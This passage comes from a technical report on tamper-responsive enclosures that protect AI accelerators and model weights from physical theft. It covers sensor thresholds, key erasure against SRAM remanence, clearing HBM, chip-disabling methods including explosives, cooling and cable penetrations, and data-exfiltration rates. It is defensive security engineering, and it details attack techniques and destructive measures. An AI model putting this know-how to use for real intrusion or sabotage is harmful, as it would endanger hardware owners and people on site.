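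O'Gara and colleagues recommend that different protections check and trigger one another, so that an attacker cannot study each one separately. The way the controller combines sensor signals strongly affects both missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose two independent sensors each miss 10% of attacks. If either can trigger erasure, only 1% of attacks get past both, but the false alarms of the two sensors add up. If both have to agree, false alarms become very rare, but 19% of attacks succeed. A broken mesh track should probably be enough to trigger erasure by itself. An ambiguous signal, such as a small change in radio reflections, could require support from another sensor.

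### Why battery power limits sensitivity

A tamper controller that runs on a battery for years has too little power for very precise measurements. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, see this trade-off between battery life and precision as a basic conflict in the traditional design and recommend PUF-based enclosures partly for that reason.

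The conflict comes from random noise. Designers usually reduce it by averaging several readings, but averaging *n* readings reduces it only by a factor of √*n*, so halving the noise takes four times the energy. In the capacitive covers, averaging ten readings took ten times as long and cut the noise to 30% of its original level, very close to what the formula predicts.

The measuring circuit for one of those covers draws about 175 milliamps. Götte and Scheuermann budget only 0.2 milliamps for monitoring and communication combined in their rotating mesh. A battery that lasted a year at 0.2 milliamps would last about ten hours at 175. A battery-powered controller therefore has to make cruder measurements or sleep between them, which gives an attacker short periods to exploit.

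An AI server has plenty of power while plugged in, so its controller could measure precisely in service and switch to a cruder method during transport. But a thief can choose when to unplug it. A buyer can therefore count only on the protection that the cruder method provides, unless the device also has a PUF that checks the enclosure wall when power returns.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Sensor readings vary even when nobody touches the enclosure, so the designer has to decide how large a change should count as an attack. A tight threshold detects smaller intrusions but produces more false alarms.

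A small change in the alarm threshold can greatly change the number of false alarms across a data center. Suppose 10,000 enclosures each take four readings a second and the noise follows a normal distribution. With the threshold set seven standard deviations from the average, the site would have about three false alarms a year. At six standard deviations it would have about 2,500, and at five, more than 700,000. Requiring several abnormal readings in a row would reduce false alarms, but it would also give an attacker more time.

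Real noise is harder to handle than normally distributed noise, because fans start, parts warm up and materials age. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, measured how a single fan affects radio sensing. They inserted a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions in a desktop computer. Their system used a narrow radio band to avoid the regulatory problems of transmitting across 7 GHz. With the fan off, it missed 24% of insertions and gave no false alarms. With the fan on and the detection threshold unchanged, it flagged 83% of the measurements without a needle as attacks. Raising the threshold removed the false alarms, but the system then missed 77% of the insertions.

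To fix this, they put a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case, each of which can change how it reflects radio waves, and searched for a setting that kept the signal steady while the fan was running. With the original threshold, false alarms fell to 2.4% of measurements and misses to 20%. With a new threshold, there were no false alarms, but 23% of insertions went undetected. The search used no information about attacks, so a manufacturer could repeat it for every unit.

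The panel solved most of the fan problem, but the results are still far from what an AI data center would need. At four readings a second, a 2.4% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every ten seconds. A wider band would reduce the misses. The system missed none when it used the full 7 GHz with the needle at the same depth, but the panel works over only about 1 GHz.

The panel can also help against an attacker who has an exact replica of the computer. Such an attacker could learn how a needle changes the signal and transmit a correction that hides the change. If the controller keeps switching the panel between secret settings, the attacker doesn't know which correction to send. When Shaygan Tabar and colleagues simulated this kind of attack, fewer than 10% of insertions escaped detection if the band was at least 320 MHz wide.

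Short tests are also weak evidence about rare false alarms. If a system runs for *T* years without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*T* per year, at 95% confidence. The ten-day server test by Staat and colleagues can't rule out a rate of 100 false alarms a year. They also chose the threshold to fit the measurements from that same test. Even one false alarm per enclosure per century would mean 100 a year at a site with 10,000 enclosures. To show that a product's rate is no higher than that, the vendor would need about 300 machine-years without a false alarm, for example from 300 enclosed servers running for a year.

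A buyer should ask for that test with the accelerators running. O'Gara and colleagues note that existing protections have not been tested extensively with high-performance AI chips. The test should include repeated starts and stops of large jobs, fan or pump failures, and transport by truck.

### Selecting a barrier

For one accelerator or a small module, a fragile resistive envelope with a different layout on each unit is the best-supported choice, if a supplier exists. For a whole server, the most promising arrangement is probably a mesh of separately tested panels, with radio sensing as a second layer to cover the joins. If the enclosure has to disable the accelerator during an attack, at least one layer must stay active on battery power. A capacitive cover suits a buyer who mainly wants to protect stored secrets and doesn't want to maintain batteries. The rotating mesh is still a research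 project.

The table compares the barriers. Coolant pipes and fast data cables would need further protection with any of them.

| Barrier | Smallest intrusion detected | Protection without outside power | Airflow | Largest scale shown | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive envelope, Gore type | 0.3 mm hole, by geometry | Full, while the battery lasts | None | Plug-in card | Long commercial use, including at Level 4; Gore's own product discontinued |
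| Capacitive PUF cover | 0.3 mm hole in drilling tests; skilled repairs hid much of the damage | No key present to steal, but no response until the next start | None | Cover 14 cm square | 115 prototype covers, aimed at Level 3 |
| Radio sensing | 0.1 mm needle 16 mm deep in an empty box; 1 mm needle 40 mm deep in most well-covered positions of a running server | Only with a battery | Yes, through small vents | Whole rack server | Laboratory tests of up to ten days |
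| Rotating mesh | Depends on the mesh; the attacker must brake it or cut a large opening while it moves | Only with a battery that can drive the motor, at about 10 W | Yes, through long gaps | One or two hobbyist computers | One prototype, with no published attack tests |

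## Storing keys and responding to an intrusion

Once a sensor detects an intrusion, the tamper controller has to make the secrets unreadable before the attacker can get to them. IBM's 4770 does this in less than a millisecond because the controller only has to erase the few keys that encrypt almost everything else worth stealing.

### A few keys that protect everything else

According to IBM's security policy, a small battery-backed memory built for fast erasure holds keys for AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. These keys encrypt the private keys in the card's flash memory, including the one the card uses to prove its identity. The card also encrypts customers' keys and sends them to the host computer for storage.

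The same arrangement works for a model of any size. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek V3's weights take up about 671 gigabytes, while a 256-bit key that encrypts them is 32 bytes long. An attacker who had the encrypted file but not the key would have 2²⁵⁶ possible keys to try.

The designer must decide which keys to back up. The 4770 can export a key in several shares, so that a set number of shares can rebuild the key but any smaller number reveals nothing about it. If a model's owner keeps such a backup, a false alarm does not cause data loss, because the owner can load the key into another unit. The key that proves the device's identity should have no backup, since anyone who obtained the copy could sign false reports in the device's name.

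Administrators can order an erasure through the 4770's firmware, but the hardware responds to tampering without the firmware, so a software fault can't block the response. Petrie and colleagues also separate the tamper response from the guarantee processor in their flexHEG design, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. At a site with thousands of enclosures, a remote trigger could let a single hacker disable every accelerator.

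### Why the controller overwrites the keys

Battery-backed keys are usually stored in static memory (SRAM), where each cell holds a bit as a voltage. When the power goes off, the charge leaks away through the cell's transistors, and the bit remains readable until the charge is gone. This effect is called remanence. *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, by Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, models the retention time as increasing exponentially with cold, in proportion to e^(qV/ηkT). Here *V* is the voltage at which the transistors switch on, *T* is the absolute temperature, *q* and *k* are physical constants, and *η* depends on the transistors' shape and material.

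To measure the effect, they stored a picture in a microcontroller's memory and cut the power for different lengths of time. At room temperature, the picture began to break up after 14 milliseconds and had disappeared after 45. At −25 °C, it was still almost perfect after 600 milliseconds.

Some older chips kept their contents far longer. Skorobogatov (2002), in *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, tested eight SRAM chips made between 1987 and 2000. At room temperature, they kept data for 12 milliseconds to 3.5 seconds with the power pin shorted to ground, and for 37 milliseconds to 13 seconds with it disconnected. Each chip lost its data two to five times faster with the pin shorted, which supports IBM's choice of a crowbar for the 4758. Several chips also kept data dangerously long above −20 °C, the traditional alarm threshold.

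The chip that drew the least standby current kept its data the longest, and the one that drew the most lost it first. Unfortunately, a designer who wants the battery to last would naturally choose a chip with a low standby current. A chip's age doesn't reliably predict how long it keeps its data. Hoque and colleagues found that chips with smaller transistors lost their data sooner, but one of Skorobogatov's newer chips outlasted an older one from the same maker. Leakage explains both results, so a designer should measure retention on samples. Skorobogatov suggests standby current as a quick check on variation within a batch.

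Erasing most of a key may not be enough. If an attacker recovers a 128-bit key with 13 wrong bits but doesn't know which ones, there are about 2⁵⁸ possibilities. Skorobogatov calculates that 10,000 computers, each testing a billion keys per second, would need about six hours to try them all. With 25 wrong bits, the same computers would need roughly 800,000 years. A longer key gives more margin, since about 2¹¹⁸ possibilities remain if 10% of the bits in a 256-bit key are wrong.

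Attackers have other ways to defeat a simple power cut. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes an attack that needs no cooling and uses the separate power supplies inside modern chips to preserve memory while the rest of the chip restarts. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) describes how a secret held in SRAM leaves an imprint in the cells, which can influence the values they take when power returns. The controller can limit this by regularly inverting every bit of the stored key. *Chypothermia* (2026) describes an attack on chips at extremely low temperatures. The attacker doesn't have to run any code on the chip, so a start-up program that clears the memory would be no defence.

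For these reasons, the controller should overwrite the keys while the memory still has power, and then short the supply. IBM avoided overwriting keys in the 4758 because it would have depended on a working processor, but the 4770's tamper controller overwrites them itself, with zeros or random values.

Low temperatures trigger erasure of the keys because cold gives an attacker more time to recover them if overwriting fails. The sensor has to act while the controller and battery still work properly, before anyone cuts into the enclosure. The 4770 triggers erasure at about −38 °C, well below the traditional threshold. Fast overwriting probably makes this safe, and the lower threshold keeps some cards from erasing their keys in cold aircraft holds. A design that relied only on power loss to erase keys would need a warmer threshold, based on measurements of its own memory chips.

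### What the battery costs

According to Immler and colleagues, the manufacturer of a battery-backed enclosure has to arm the sensors at the factory, and the battery has to power them from then on, including during shipping. Cold and vibration are often worse in transit than in a server room, so many false alarms may happen before the device is put into use. Manufacturers typically pay for priority shipping as well as insulated packaging like IBM's. Batteries also add bulk and narrow the permitted temperature range. HP's Atalla module uses ten batteries, two on its carrier board and eight on an expansion card.

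Suppose a site has 10,000 enclosures and each battery lasts five years (an invented figure). Staff would replace 2,000 batteries a year, or about eight every working day. The power can't lapse during a replacement, so each enclosure needs a second battery holder, and the technician has to connect the new battery before removing the old one. If one replacement in 1,000 still went wrong, maintenance alone would trigger two erasures a year.

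If the battery runs flat, the owner loses the keys, as happens on the 4770. To make the battery last longer, the designer can power the controller from the server during normal operation and use the battery only during outages, transport and storage.

False alarms in transit do less harm if the device leaves the factory with only its own identity key and the customer loads the model's keys after it arrives. A unit that erased itself on the way would go back to the manufacturer without any loss of customer data. The manufacturer would still have to determine whether cold or an attack had triggered the erasure. IBM decided not to revive its cards because of this problem.

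### Deriving the key from the enclosure

An enclosure with a PUF needs no battery because it measures the key afresh at every start. Immler and colleagues built a capacitive cover that works this way.

During enrollment, the factory measures the finished cover, derives the key for the first time and uses it to encrypt the device's secrets. It then stores correction data, called helper data, and discards the key. The device needs the helper data to derive the same key later, because two measurements of the same cover never agree exactly.

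Suppose the circuit rounds each reading to an interval 10 units wide, and the factory gets a reading of 48, which falls between 40 and 50. The reading is 3 above the middle of that interval, so the factory stores the number 3. In the field, noise raises the reading to 51, which is in the next interval, but the circuit subtracts the stored 3 and gets 48, which is in the correct one. Someone who reads the stored number learns where the original reading lay within its interval but not which interval it was in, and the key depends on the interval.

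With this correction, noise pushes at most about 0.1% of the readings into the wrong interval at room temperature. The cover supplies 128 readings, so up to 12% of starts would have at least one error, and a single error would produce a completely different key. An error-correcting code therefore has to fix the remaining errors. A code that can fix more errors also lets an attacker do more damage to the cover without losing the key, so it shouldn't be stronger than the noise requires.

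When the device starts, the measuring circuit checks the tracks for breaks and shorts, takes its readings, reconstructs the key and decrypts the secrets. It also keeps sending the main computer a "heartbeat" signal at a randomized frequency. If the alarm signals indicate tampering, the computer erases the secrets in its working memory. The computer can have the measuring circuit decrypt data but never receives the key.

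The prototype takes 384 milliseconds to measure the cover when it averages ten readings. This is shorter than the delay of seconds that Petrie and Aarne warn of, but hundreds of times longer than IBM's erasure takes. The device therefore relies on the faster check for broken tracks while it runs.

A key derived from a physical unclonable function (PUF) is as exposed as any other key while the device is using it. Some PUFs can generate many different keys, but this doesn't solve the problem, because data encrypted under one key needs that same key each time it is decrypted. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the chip and the enclosure so that nobody can reach the wires carrying the key without first destroying the PUF.

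Another possibility is to destroy the PUF on command. Moore, in *IEEE Spectrum*, describes a key-generating circuit that can destroy itself by short-circuiting its transistors. Eric Hunt-Schroeder worked on it as a doctoral student, in response to reports that researchers had cloned SRAM-based PUFs with an electron microscope. Such a circuit would protect the key, but an accelerator that didn't need the key could keep computing.

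### Clearing the weights from memory

Erasing a key protects only data that is encrypted at that moment, and weights in use may not be. Sources disagree about whether Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators encrypt the weights in their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that Blackwell introduced HBM encryption, although its tests covered only the older H100. *CloakLM* (2026) states that both generations control access to HBM but leave the weights in it unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights in GPU memory as protected, which could mean either encryption or access control.

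Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the newer Vera Rubin system protects GPU memory, but not whether the system encrypts the memory's contents. If that protection is only access control, it stops other software from reading the weights but may not stop someone who has opened the package. A designer should assume that the weights are in plaintext unless the chipmaker confirms otherwise in writing.

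Cutting the power is the simplest way to clear HBM, but the least certain. Dynamic memory loses its data over seconds, or more slowly in the cold. HBM runs hot and is hard to reach, which probably helps, but the designer should measure how long it keeps data without power. The safety margin needs to be wider than for a key, because a model with some damaged weights might still work, or an attacker might repair it with a little further training, whereas a key with a fifth of its bits wrong is useless.

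Overwriting the memory is more thorough, but the accelerator itself has to do it. A Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM, according to Wccftech, with a speed of about 22 terabytes per second, according to VentureBeat. Filling it with zeros would therefore take at least 13 milliseconds, plus the time to interrupt the current job. If the whole process took 100 milliseconds and the accelerator drew 2,000 watts (both are assumptions), the enclosure would need 200 joules of stored energy, because an attacker might already have cut the mains power. A capacitor bank could store that much. The designer would also have to ensure that crashed or malicious software couldn't block the overwrite.

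If HBM were encrypted, erasing another key, inside the accelerator, would make its contents unreadable. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would use 11% of an H100's computing power, assuming 75 operations per byte at 3 terabytes per second. For Rubin's memory, the same method gives about 1.65 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or more than 80% of an H100's computing power. *CloakLM* calls the overhead prohibitive, which seems right if the accelerator's general arithmetic units have to do the encryption. Dedicated encryption circuits might make the overhead acceptable, but only the chipmaker can add them.

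For current accelerators, the best available response is probably to stop the job, overwrite the HBM and then cut the power. The processor's caches also need clearing. Thiergart and colleagues want weights to be decrypted only inside the accelerator and protected even against physical attack. Because HBM holds plaintext, meeting that goal depends on how quickly the enclosure can erase it.

### Ways to disable an accelerator for good

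Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable a chip that could still compute after its keys are erased: a surge from stored charge, antifuses and nanothermite.

A surge design uses large capacitors that charge during normal operation and discharge into critical parts of the chip after an alarm. A manufacturer could add them to an existing board. The designer would have to show that the surge ruins the processor and not just a voltage regulator, which a repair shop could replace. Capacitors lose their charge over time, so a battery has to top them up while the hardware is in storage to prevent a thief from disabling the surge by waiting.

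An antifuse is a tiny connection that starts open and closes permanently when it receives a high voltage. Chipmakers already use antifuses in write-once memory. If an accelerator needed a particular pattern of open and closed antifuses to work, an alarm could disable it by closing thousands of them. The high-voltage source would have to sit inside the enclosure, where an attacker couldn't disconnect it first.

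Nanothermite burns extremely hot. A small electrical pulse would ignite a layer of it on the chip's surface. Petrie and Aarne call this approach more experimental.

Florentine F (2025), in *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, tested commercial explosives as a cheaper alternative, using eight setups on Nvidia P100s, an accelerator from 2016. Four setups destroyed the chip and one dislodged it. The other three left it intact or had no clear effect. Florentine F concludes that a well-placed charge is reliable and suitable for immediate deployment, but the published results list only one outcome per setup, and the work on containment and transport certification has yet to be done. Operators seem unlikely to accept even a few accidental explosions a year in a building where people work.

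*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes security blocks that stop a chip by default, so no alarm has to destroy anything. Each block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorizes its use. The authorizer signs a licence for that number. The block verifies the signature with a public key built into its wiring, then adds to its usage allowance, which falls by one with every operation. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, so a thief who unplugs the machine gets a locked chip.

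The blocks need not contain any secrets an attacker could steal. The design aims to stop a covert project with $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. It has not been built, and it moves some of the risk to the authorizer. Anyone who stole the signing keys could unlock the chips, and if every copy of the keys were lost, the chips would stay locked forever.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a simpler off-switch, a module that disables or slows a processor on receiving a 64-byte authenticated message. Forzani verified it only in simulation, on the circuit designs of two small GPUs. It would take up less than a millionth of a large GPU's area, and it checks a message in about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond on a modern chip. Unlike the security blocks, it acts only after receiving a message,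 so a thief could defeat it by isolating the chip. A tamper controller inside the same enclosure could solve this by sending the message.

| Method | Effect | Maturity | Safety | Fits existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-charge surge | Should burn out critical circuits; needs proof that nobody can repair the chip | Familiar components, but no published accelerator test found | Shock and fire risk during maintenance | Yes, with changes to the board |
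| Antifuses | Permanently disrupts circuits across the chip | Established in memory; unproven for this purpose | Damage stays inside the chip | No |
| Nanothermite | Melts or burns critical parts | Experimental | Intense heat; needs containment | Possibly, if applied after manufacture |
| Explosive charge | Shatters the chip if well placed | Eight setups tested, with mixed results | Needs permits, containment and transport approval | Yes, with changes to the cooling hardware |
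| Authorization blocks | Locks the chip until it receives new licences | Published design; no chip made | No physical hazard, but depends on the authorizer | No |

For existing accelerators, a stored-charge surge looks most practical, provided tests show it ruins the chip beyond repair. For new chips, authorization blocks look better because a mistake doesn't destroy the hardware. Chipmakers could combine them with antifuses for cases where a lock isn't enough.

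### What false alarms would cost a large site

Suppose a site has 80,000 accelerators in 10,000 enclosures of 8, and each year 0.1% of the enclosures trip without an attack. The site will have an average of 10 false trips a year. If every trip permanently disables the contents, it will lose an average of 80 accelerators a year.

Larger enclosures do not change the average number of accelerators lost to false trips each year. With 72 accelerators in each enclosure, the site has about 1,111 enclosures and 1.1 false trips a year, so it again loses an average of 80 accelerators. In general, if *N* accelerators are in enclosures of size *s* and a fraction *p* of the enclosures trip, the expected loss is (*N*/*s*) × *p* × *s* = *Np*, which does not depend on enclosure size.

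Larger enclosures make losses rarer but bigger, though. If trips are independent, a site with 72 accelerators per enclosure has about a one-in-three chance of a year without losses and about a 10% chance of three or more trips, in which it would lose at least 216 accelerators. With 8 per enclosure, the chance of losing that many in a year is below 1 in 100,000. The operator of the larger enclosures therefore needs bigger reserves, even though the long-run loss is the same.

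The calculation assumes that both sizes have the same false-trip rate. A larger enclosure has more wall, more sensors and more openings, and if these doubled its false-trip rate, the site would lose 160 accelerators a year. The calculation also assumes that trips are independent, which could be a more serious error. A cooling failure or a faulty firmware update could affect hundreds of enclosures at once, so the designer should test what happens when a whole room overheats, not just a single unit.

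How an enclosure responds to a trip matters more than its size. If the same 10 trips only erased keys, and the manufacturer could inspect and re-enroll the units, the site would lose some working time but might keep all 80 accelerators.

### When to pause, erase or destroy

The designer can assign each alarm to one of three responses using these rules:

1. **Pause for ordinary faults that leave the sensors working.** Overheating, a dip in the supply voltage, a small coolant leak or an expired licence should stop the accelerator until the problem is fixed. If the condition could be the start of an attack, the controller should keep monitoring and be ready to erase.

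2. **Erase when waiting could make erasure impossible.** Penetration, severe cold, radiation and dangerous voltages belong here, as does a battery that is nearly empty. With backups of the data keys, the controller can afford to erase on weaker evidence than it would need to destroy hardware.

3. **Destroy only to limit future use, and only if the chip could otherwise keep computing.** An enclosure that only protects a model's secrets doesn't need to ruin the accelerator once it has cleared the keys and weights. The owner can decide after an inspection whether to trust the unit with new ones.

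4. **Reserve destruction for clear signs of penetration.** A broken mesh track can justify it if tests show that tracks almost never break by accident. An ambiguous signal should at most erase the keys.

5. **Don't let an empty battery defeat the limits.** If an enclosure relies on destruction, it has to disable the accelerator before the battery runs out, or a thief can leave it on a shelf until the sensors stop. The cost is that a forgotten spare in a warehouse will destroy itself, so the controller should give months of warning. A chip that stays locked without a licence avoids this problem.

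6. **Clear the memory before damaging the chip.** The controller should erase the keys immediately, have the accelerator overwrite its HBM, and only then disable the processor. If the processor fails first, it can't clear the weights. The time this takes counts towards the response time, so testers should measure the whole sequence with the mains power disconnected.

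## Fitting the enclosure around accelerators

Coolant, power and data have to cross whichever barrier the designer chooses, and some parts inside will fail while the rest still work. The difficulty of these problems depends mostly on how much hardware the enclosure surrounds, so the designer should decide its size first.

### How much to enclose

Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries ranging from a single chip to a data center. The table compares five boundary sizes, with Nvidia's NVL72 as the example for the board, tray and rack. The areas are rough estimates for a package 8 cm square, a board of 20 by 50 cm, a tray of 44 by 80 cm, a rack 2.2 meters tall, and a room of 20 by 10 meters that holds 50 racks.

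| Boundary | Accelerators one breach exposes | Wall area | Wall area per accelerator | Help needed from the chip maker | Links that cross the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | 0.014 m² | 0.014 m² | A redesigned package | Everything except HBM traffic |
| Board | 2 | 0.26 m² | 0.13 m² | Detailed board and cooling drawings | NVLink, network and management links |
| Tray | 4 | 0.8 m² | 0.2 m² | Little; the server maker matters more | NVLink, network and management links |
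| Rack | 72 | 8.8 m² | 0.12 m² | Little or none | Network links to other racks and storage |
| Room | 3,600 | 640 m² | 0.18 m² | None | The data center's outside links |

The wall area per accelerator hardly changes as the enclosure grows from a board to a room, because larger enclosures also contain host processors, switches, power supplies and empty space. A larger enclosure therefore saves little sensing material, and it is harder to manufacture. For example, surrounding one rack with a pair of mesh layers that leaves no gaps would need nearly 60 km of track.

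A barrier inside the package is the only option that uses much less material, and only the chip maker can add one. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. The new chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. But the barrier would protect the chip from early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need a focused ion beam to get past it.

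AMD is about to sell something similar for a different kind of chip. Its press release of 12 November 2026, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, announced the Versal TR family of programmable chips for security-critical systems. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that most high-performance chips sit face down in their packages, with the bare back of the silicon facing up. Near-infrared light passes through silicon, so an attacker who removes the lid and thins the chip can watch its transistors switch or cause faults with a laser. AMD covers the whole back with a second die full of sensors, and the chip will not start if someone tampers with that die or removes it.

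Samples are due in the second half of 2027. AMD warns that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof". An accelerator would also need more than one protected die. O'Gara and colleagues identify the connections between processor, memory and interposer (the base that wires them together) as a separate risk. For an older family of chips, AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) advises customers at high risk of physical attack to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures, coatings or potting.

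Retrofits are easier at the scale of a tray or rack, because the designer needs to know little about the accelerator and an enclosure with standard outer dimensions fits into existing data centers. O'Gara and colleagues also recommend pairing the components, so that each one checks the others' identifiers and stops working if someone has swapped one. That would make it harder to move an accelerator from a broken enclosure into an ordinary server.

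The largest boundary is the room or building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities with one-way data links and restricted physical access. Operators could build these with existing technology, but the fixed software and limited connectivity would rule out most commercial work. For sites where the operator might cheat, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, proposes combining cheap enclosures with sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections.

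*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every link between the accelerators and the outside world. The device overwrites unused fields in network headers, evens out the timing and records a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the content. An inspector can later demand the data behind any hash and have a separate, secure cluster check it. Passive optical splitters let both sides observe the same signal, so neither has to trust the other's processor.

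This design still allows a sizeable leak. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cheating operator could hide tens of megabits per second in a busy cluster's AI output. At 30 megabits per second, smuggling out a model the size of DeepSeek V3 (671 gigabytes) would take about two days. They also assume that data has no other path out of the building, which requires physical monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues would add a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth wherever systems hold the most sensitive weights. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, smuggling out the same model would take about two months.

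### Pipes through the wall

In a server with eight B200s, the accelerators alone give off 9.6 kilowatts of heat. A liter of water absorbs about 4,190 joules for each degree it warms, so if the water warms by 10 °C, removing this heat takes 9,600 ÷ (4,190 × 10) = 0.23 liters per second, or 14 liters per minute. At 1.5 meters per second, the pipe into the enclosure needs a bore of about 14 mm, and a second pipe must carry the water back out.

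The bore grows with the square root of the power. One 1,200-watt chip needs a 5 mm bore, eight 2,000-watt chips would need 18 mm, and the 72 accelerators in a rack need 42 mm. All are much wider than the 0.3 mm holes that a good mesh detects.

In direct-to-chip cooling, the water stays inside sealed tubing and cold plates, which are hollow metal blocks pressed against the chips. A tool pushed up the pipe still has to cut through metal to reach the electronics. The inner surface of the plumbing is therefore part of the boundary, and the designer has to protect it as carefully as the case. Mesh can wrap the tubing inside the enclosure, but the cold plate is harder to protect because an attacker who drills through its base reaches the chip directly.

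A perforated plate where the coolant pipe crosses the wall would keep large tools out. About 2,200 holes of 0.3 mm have the same total area as the 14 mm bore. If the plate is 5 mm thick, the pressure drop should be only a few thousand pascals, a small load for a pump. Sensing tracks between the holes would break if anyone tried to enlarge the holes, and a second plate with offset holes would block any straight path through. The holes could clog, so the coolant would need a fine filter outside the wall. These figures are calculated, and a designer would have to build the plate and try to defeat it before relying on it.

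Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam for air-cooled enclosures. Air can pass through the foam, but there is no straight path through it to the inside, and a radio sensor would monitor the foam's particular shape. They also mention a similar layer for liquid cooling. Water absorbs microwaves strongly, so radio sensing probably suits the air-cooled version better.

Even with foam, air cooling needs very large openings. Removing 9.6 kilowatts with a 20 °C rise takes about 0.4 cubic meters of air per second. At 5 meters per second, the intake would need an area of 0.08 m², twice the front area of a server case 45 cm wide and 9 cm high. The foam would slow the air further. Air cooling might still work for a taller case or for less powerful accelerators.

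Another of Petrie and Aarne's options is a sealed loop of coolant inside the enclosure, which passes its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger at the wall. The outer pipes are no narrower, but a tool pushed through them would reach the exchanger's plates, with more coolant behind them, instead of a cold plate on a chip. The sealed loop can also serve as a sensor, because its pressure should closely follow its temperature, so a sudden drop in pressure means a leak or an intrusion. In an open loop, the pressure also drops whenever staff disconnect a hose.

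The exchanger can be compact. Assuming a realistic transfer rate of 4,000 watts per square meter per degree of temperature difference, moving 9.6 kilowatts across a 5 °C difference takes about half a square meter of thin plate, which folds into a block of one or two liters. Because of that difference, either the chips run 5 °C hotter or the building supplies cooler water. The more serious drawback is that the pump is now inside the sealed enclosure, where nobody can replace it, so the loop needs at least two pumps.

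The last option is to put the barrier between the chip and the cold plate, so that no coolant crosses it. Such a barrier has to conduct heat extremely well. If a B200's 1,200 watts leave through 16 square centimeters of silicon, a 0.24 mm layer of ordinary plastic would have to be about 900 °C hotter on one side than the other. The capacitive covers that Immler and colleagues built are that thick, and the copper in them would help, but not nearly enough. A silicon sensor die 0.3 mm thick would add only about 2 °C, plus a little for the bond. AMD's approach therefore looks thermally possible for an accelerator, while a mesh on plastic film does not.

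The sealed loop with a heat exchanger looks best for a retrofit, with a baffle in each pipe as a second defence. Inside the enclosure, rigid metal tubing is preferable to flexible hoses, which might shift as the flow changes and disturb a radio sensor.

### Temperature limits for the sensors

The IBM 4770 resets at about 83 °C and triggers erasure at about 90 °C, so a tamper controller with the same thresholds cannot sit right beside a busy accelerator. It can instead be mounted with its battery on the incoming water pipe. If the water enters at 40 °C and leaves at 50 °C, both stay near 40 °C, the highest air temperature that IBM permits around its card. The enclosure wall would probably stay near 50 °C, within the −20 to +60 °C range in which Immler and colleagues tested their covers.

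A cooling failure is more dangerous than normal operation because it could trigger erasure. If the pump stops and the heat goes into 5 kg of copper and a liter of water, 9.6 kilowatts raises the temperature by about 1.6 °C per second. The inside climbs from 50 °C to the reset threshold in about 20 seconds and reaches the erasure threshold less than 5 seconds later. Accelerators slow down when they overheat, which gives some extra time, but the designer shouldn't depend on it. A flow sensor should cut the accelerators' power as soon as the coolant stops, long before the tamper controller gets hot.

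### Power and data through the wall

Supplying 9.6 kilowatts at 48 volts takes a current of 200 amps. If each square millimeter of copper carries 5 amps, each conductor needs a cross-section of 40 mm². A round cable that thick would need a hole about 7 mm wide, but a flat strip 1 mm thick and 40 mm wide could pass between two folds of mesh, like the flat cable in the 4758. At 400 volts, the strip would only need to be 5 mm wide, but the enclosure would need its own converters, which add heat and can fail. The supply also needs a filter like the ENFORCER R1's.

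Optical fibre suits an enclosure better than copper cable. A standard coated fibre is 0.25 mm thick, thinner than the smallest hole a good mesh reliably detects, and it carries no electrical signals that an attacker could exploit. If each of the eight accelerators has an 800-gigabit network card and each fibre carries 100 gigabits per second in one direction, the server needs 128 fibres, which fit into 11 flat ribbons about 0.3 mm thick. The modules that turn electrical signals into light would have to be inside the enclosure, where they add to the number of parts that can fail.

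NVLink is harder to pass through an enclosure wall. In an NVL72, it runs over copper from every tray to the switches, so a tray-sized enclosure has to let all that wiring through. A rack-sized enclosure keeps NVLink inside, as does one around an eight-accelerator server with its own NVLink switches, where only the slower network links have to leave.

### Encrypting what leaves

An attacker can tap a cable outside the wall, so every link that carries secrets through the wall needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne's figure of 75 operations per byte is the sum of about 50 for AES-256 encryption and about 25 for authentication. The table shows the operations each link needs per second as a share of the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second that the chip can perform.

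| Link on an H100 | Data rate | Operations per second to encrypt it | Share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 6.8 × 10¹³ | 3.4% |
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 11.4% |

(The published calculation for PCIe has 3,000 GB/s where it should have 128, but its result of 0.5% is correct.)

These percentages are a rough guide to the size and power of dedicated encryption circuits. Almost all of the H100's quoted capacity is in units that multiply matrices, and those units can't perform the substitutions and bit operations that AES needs. Encrypting the links in software would require the chip's ordinary arithmetic units and take up a far larger share of them.

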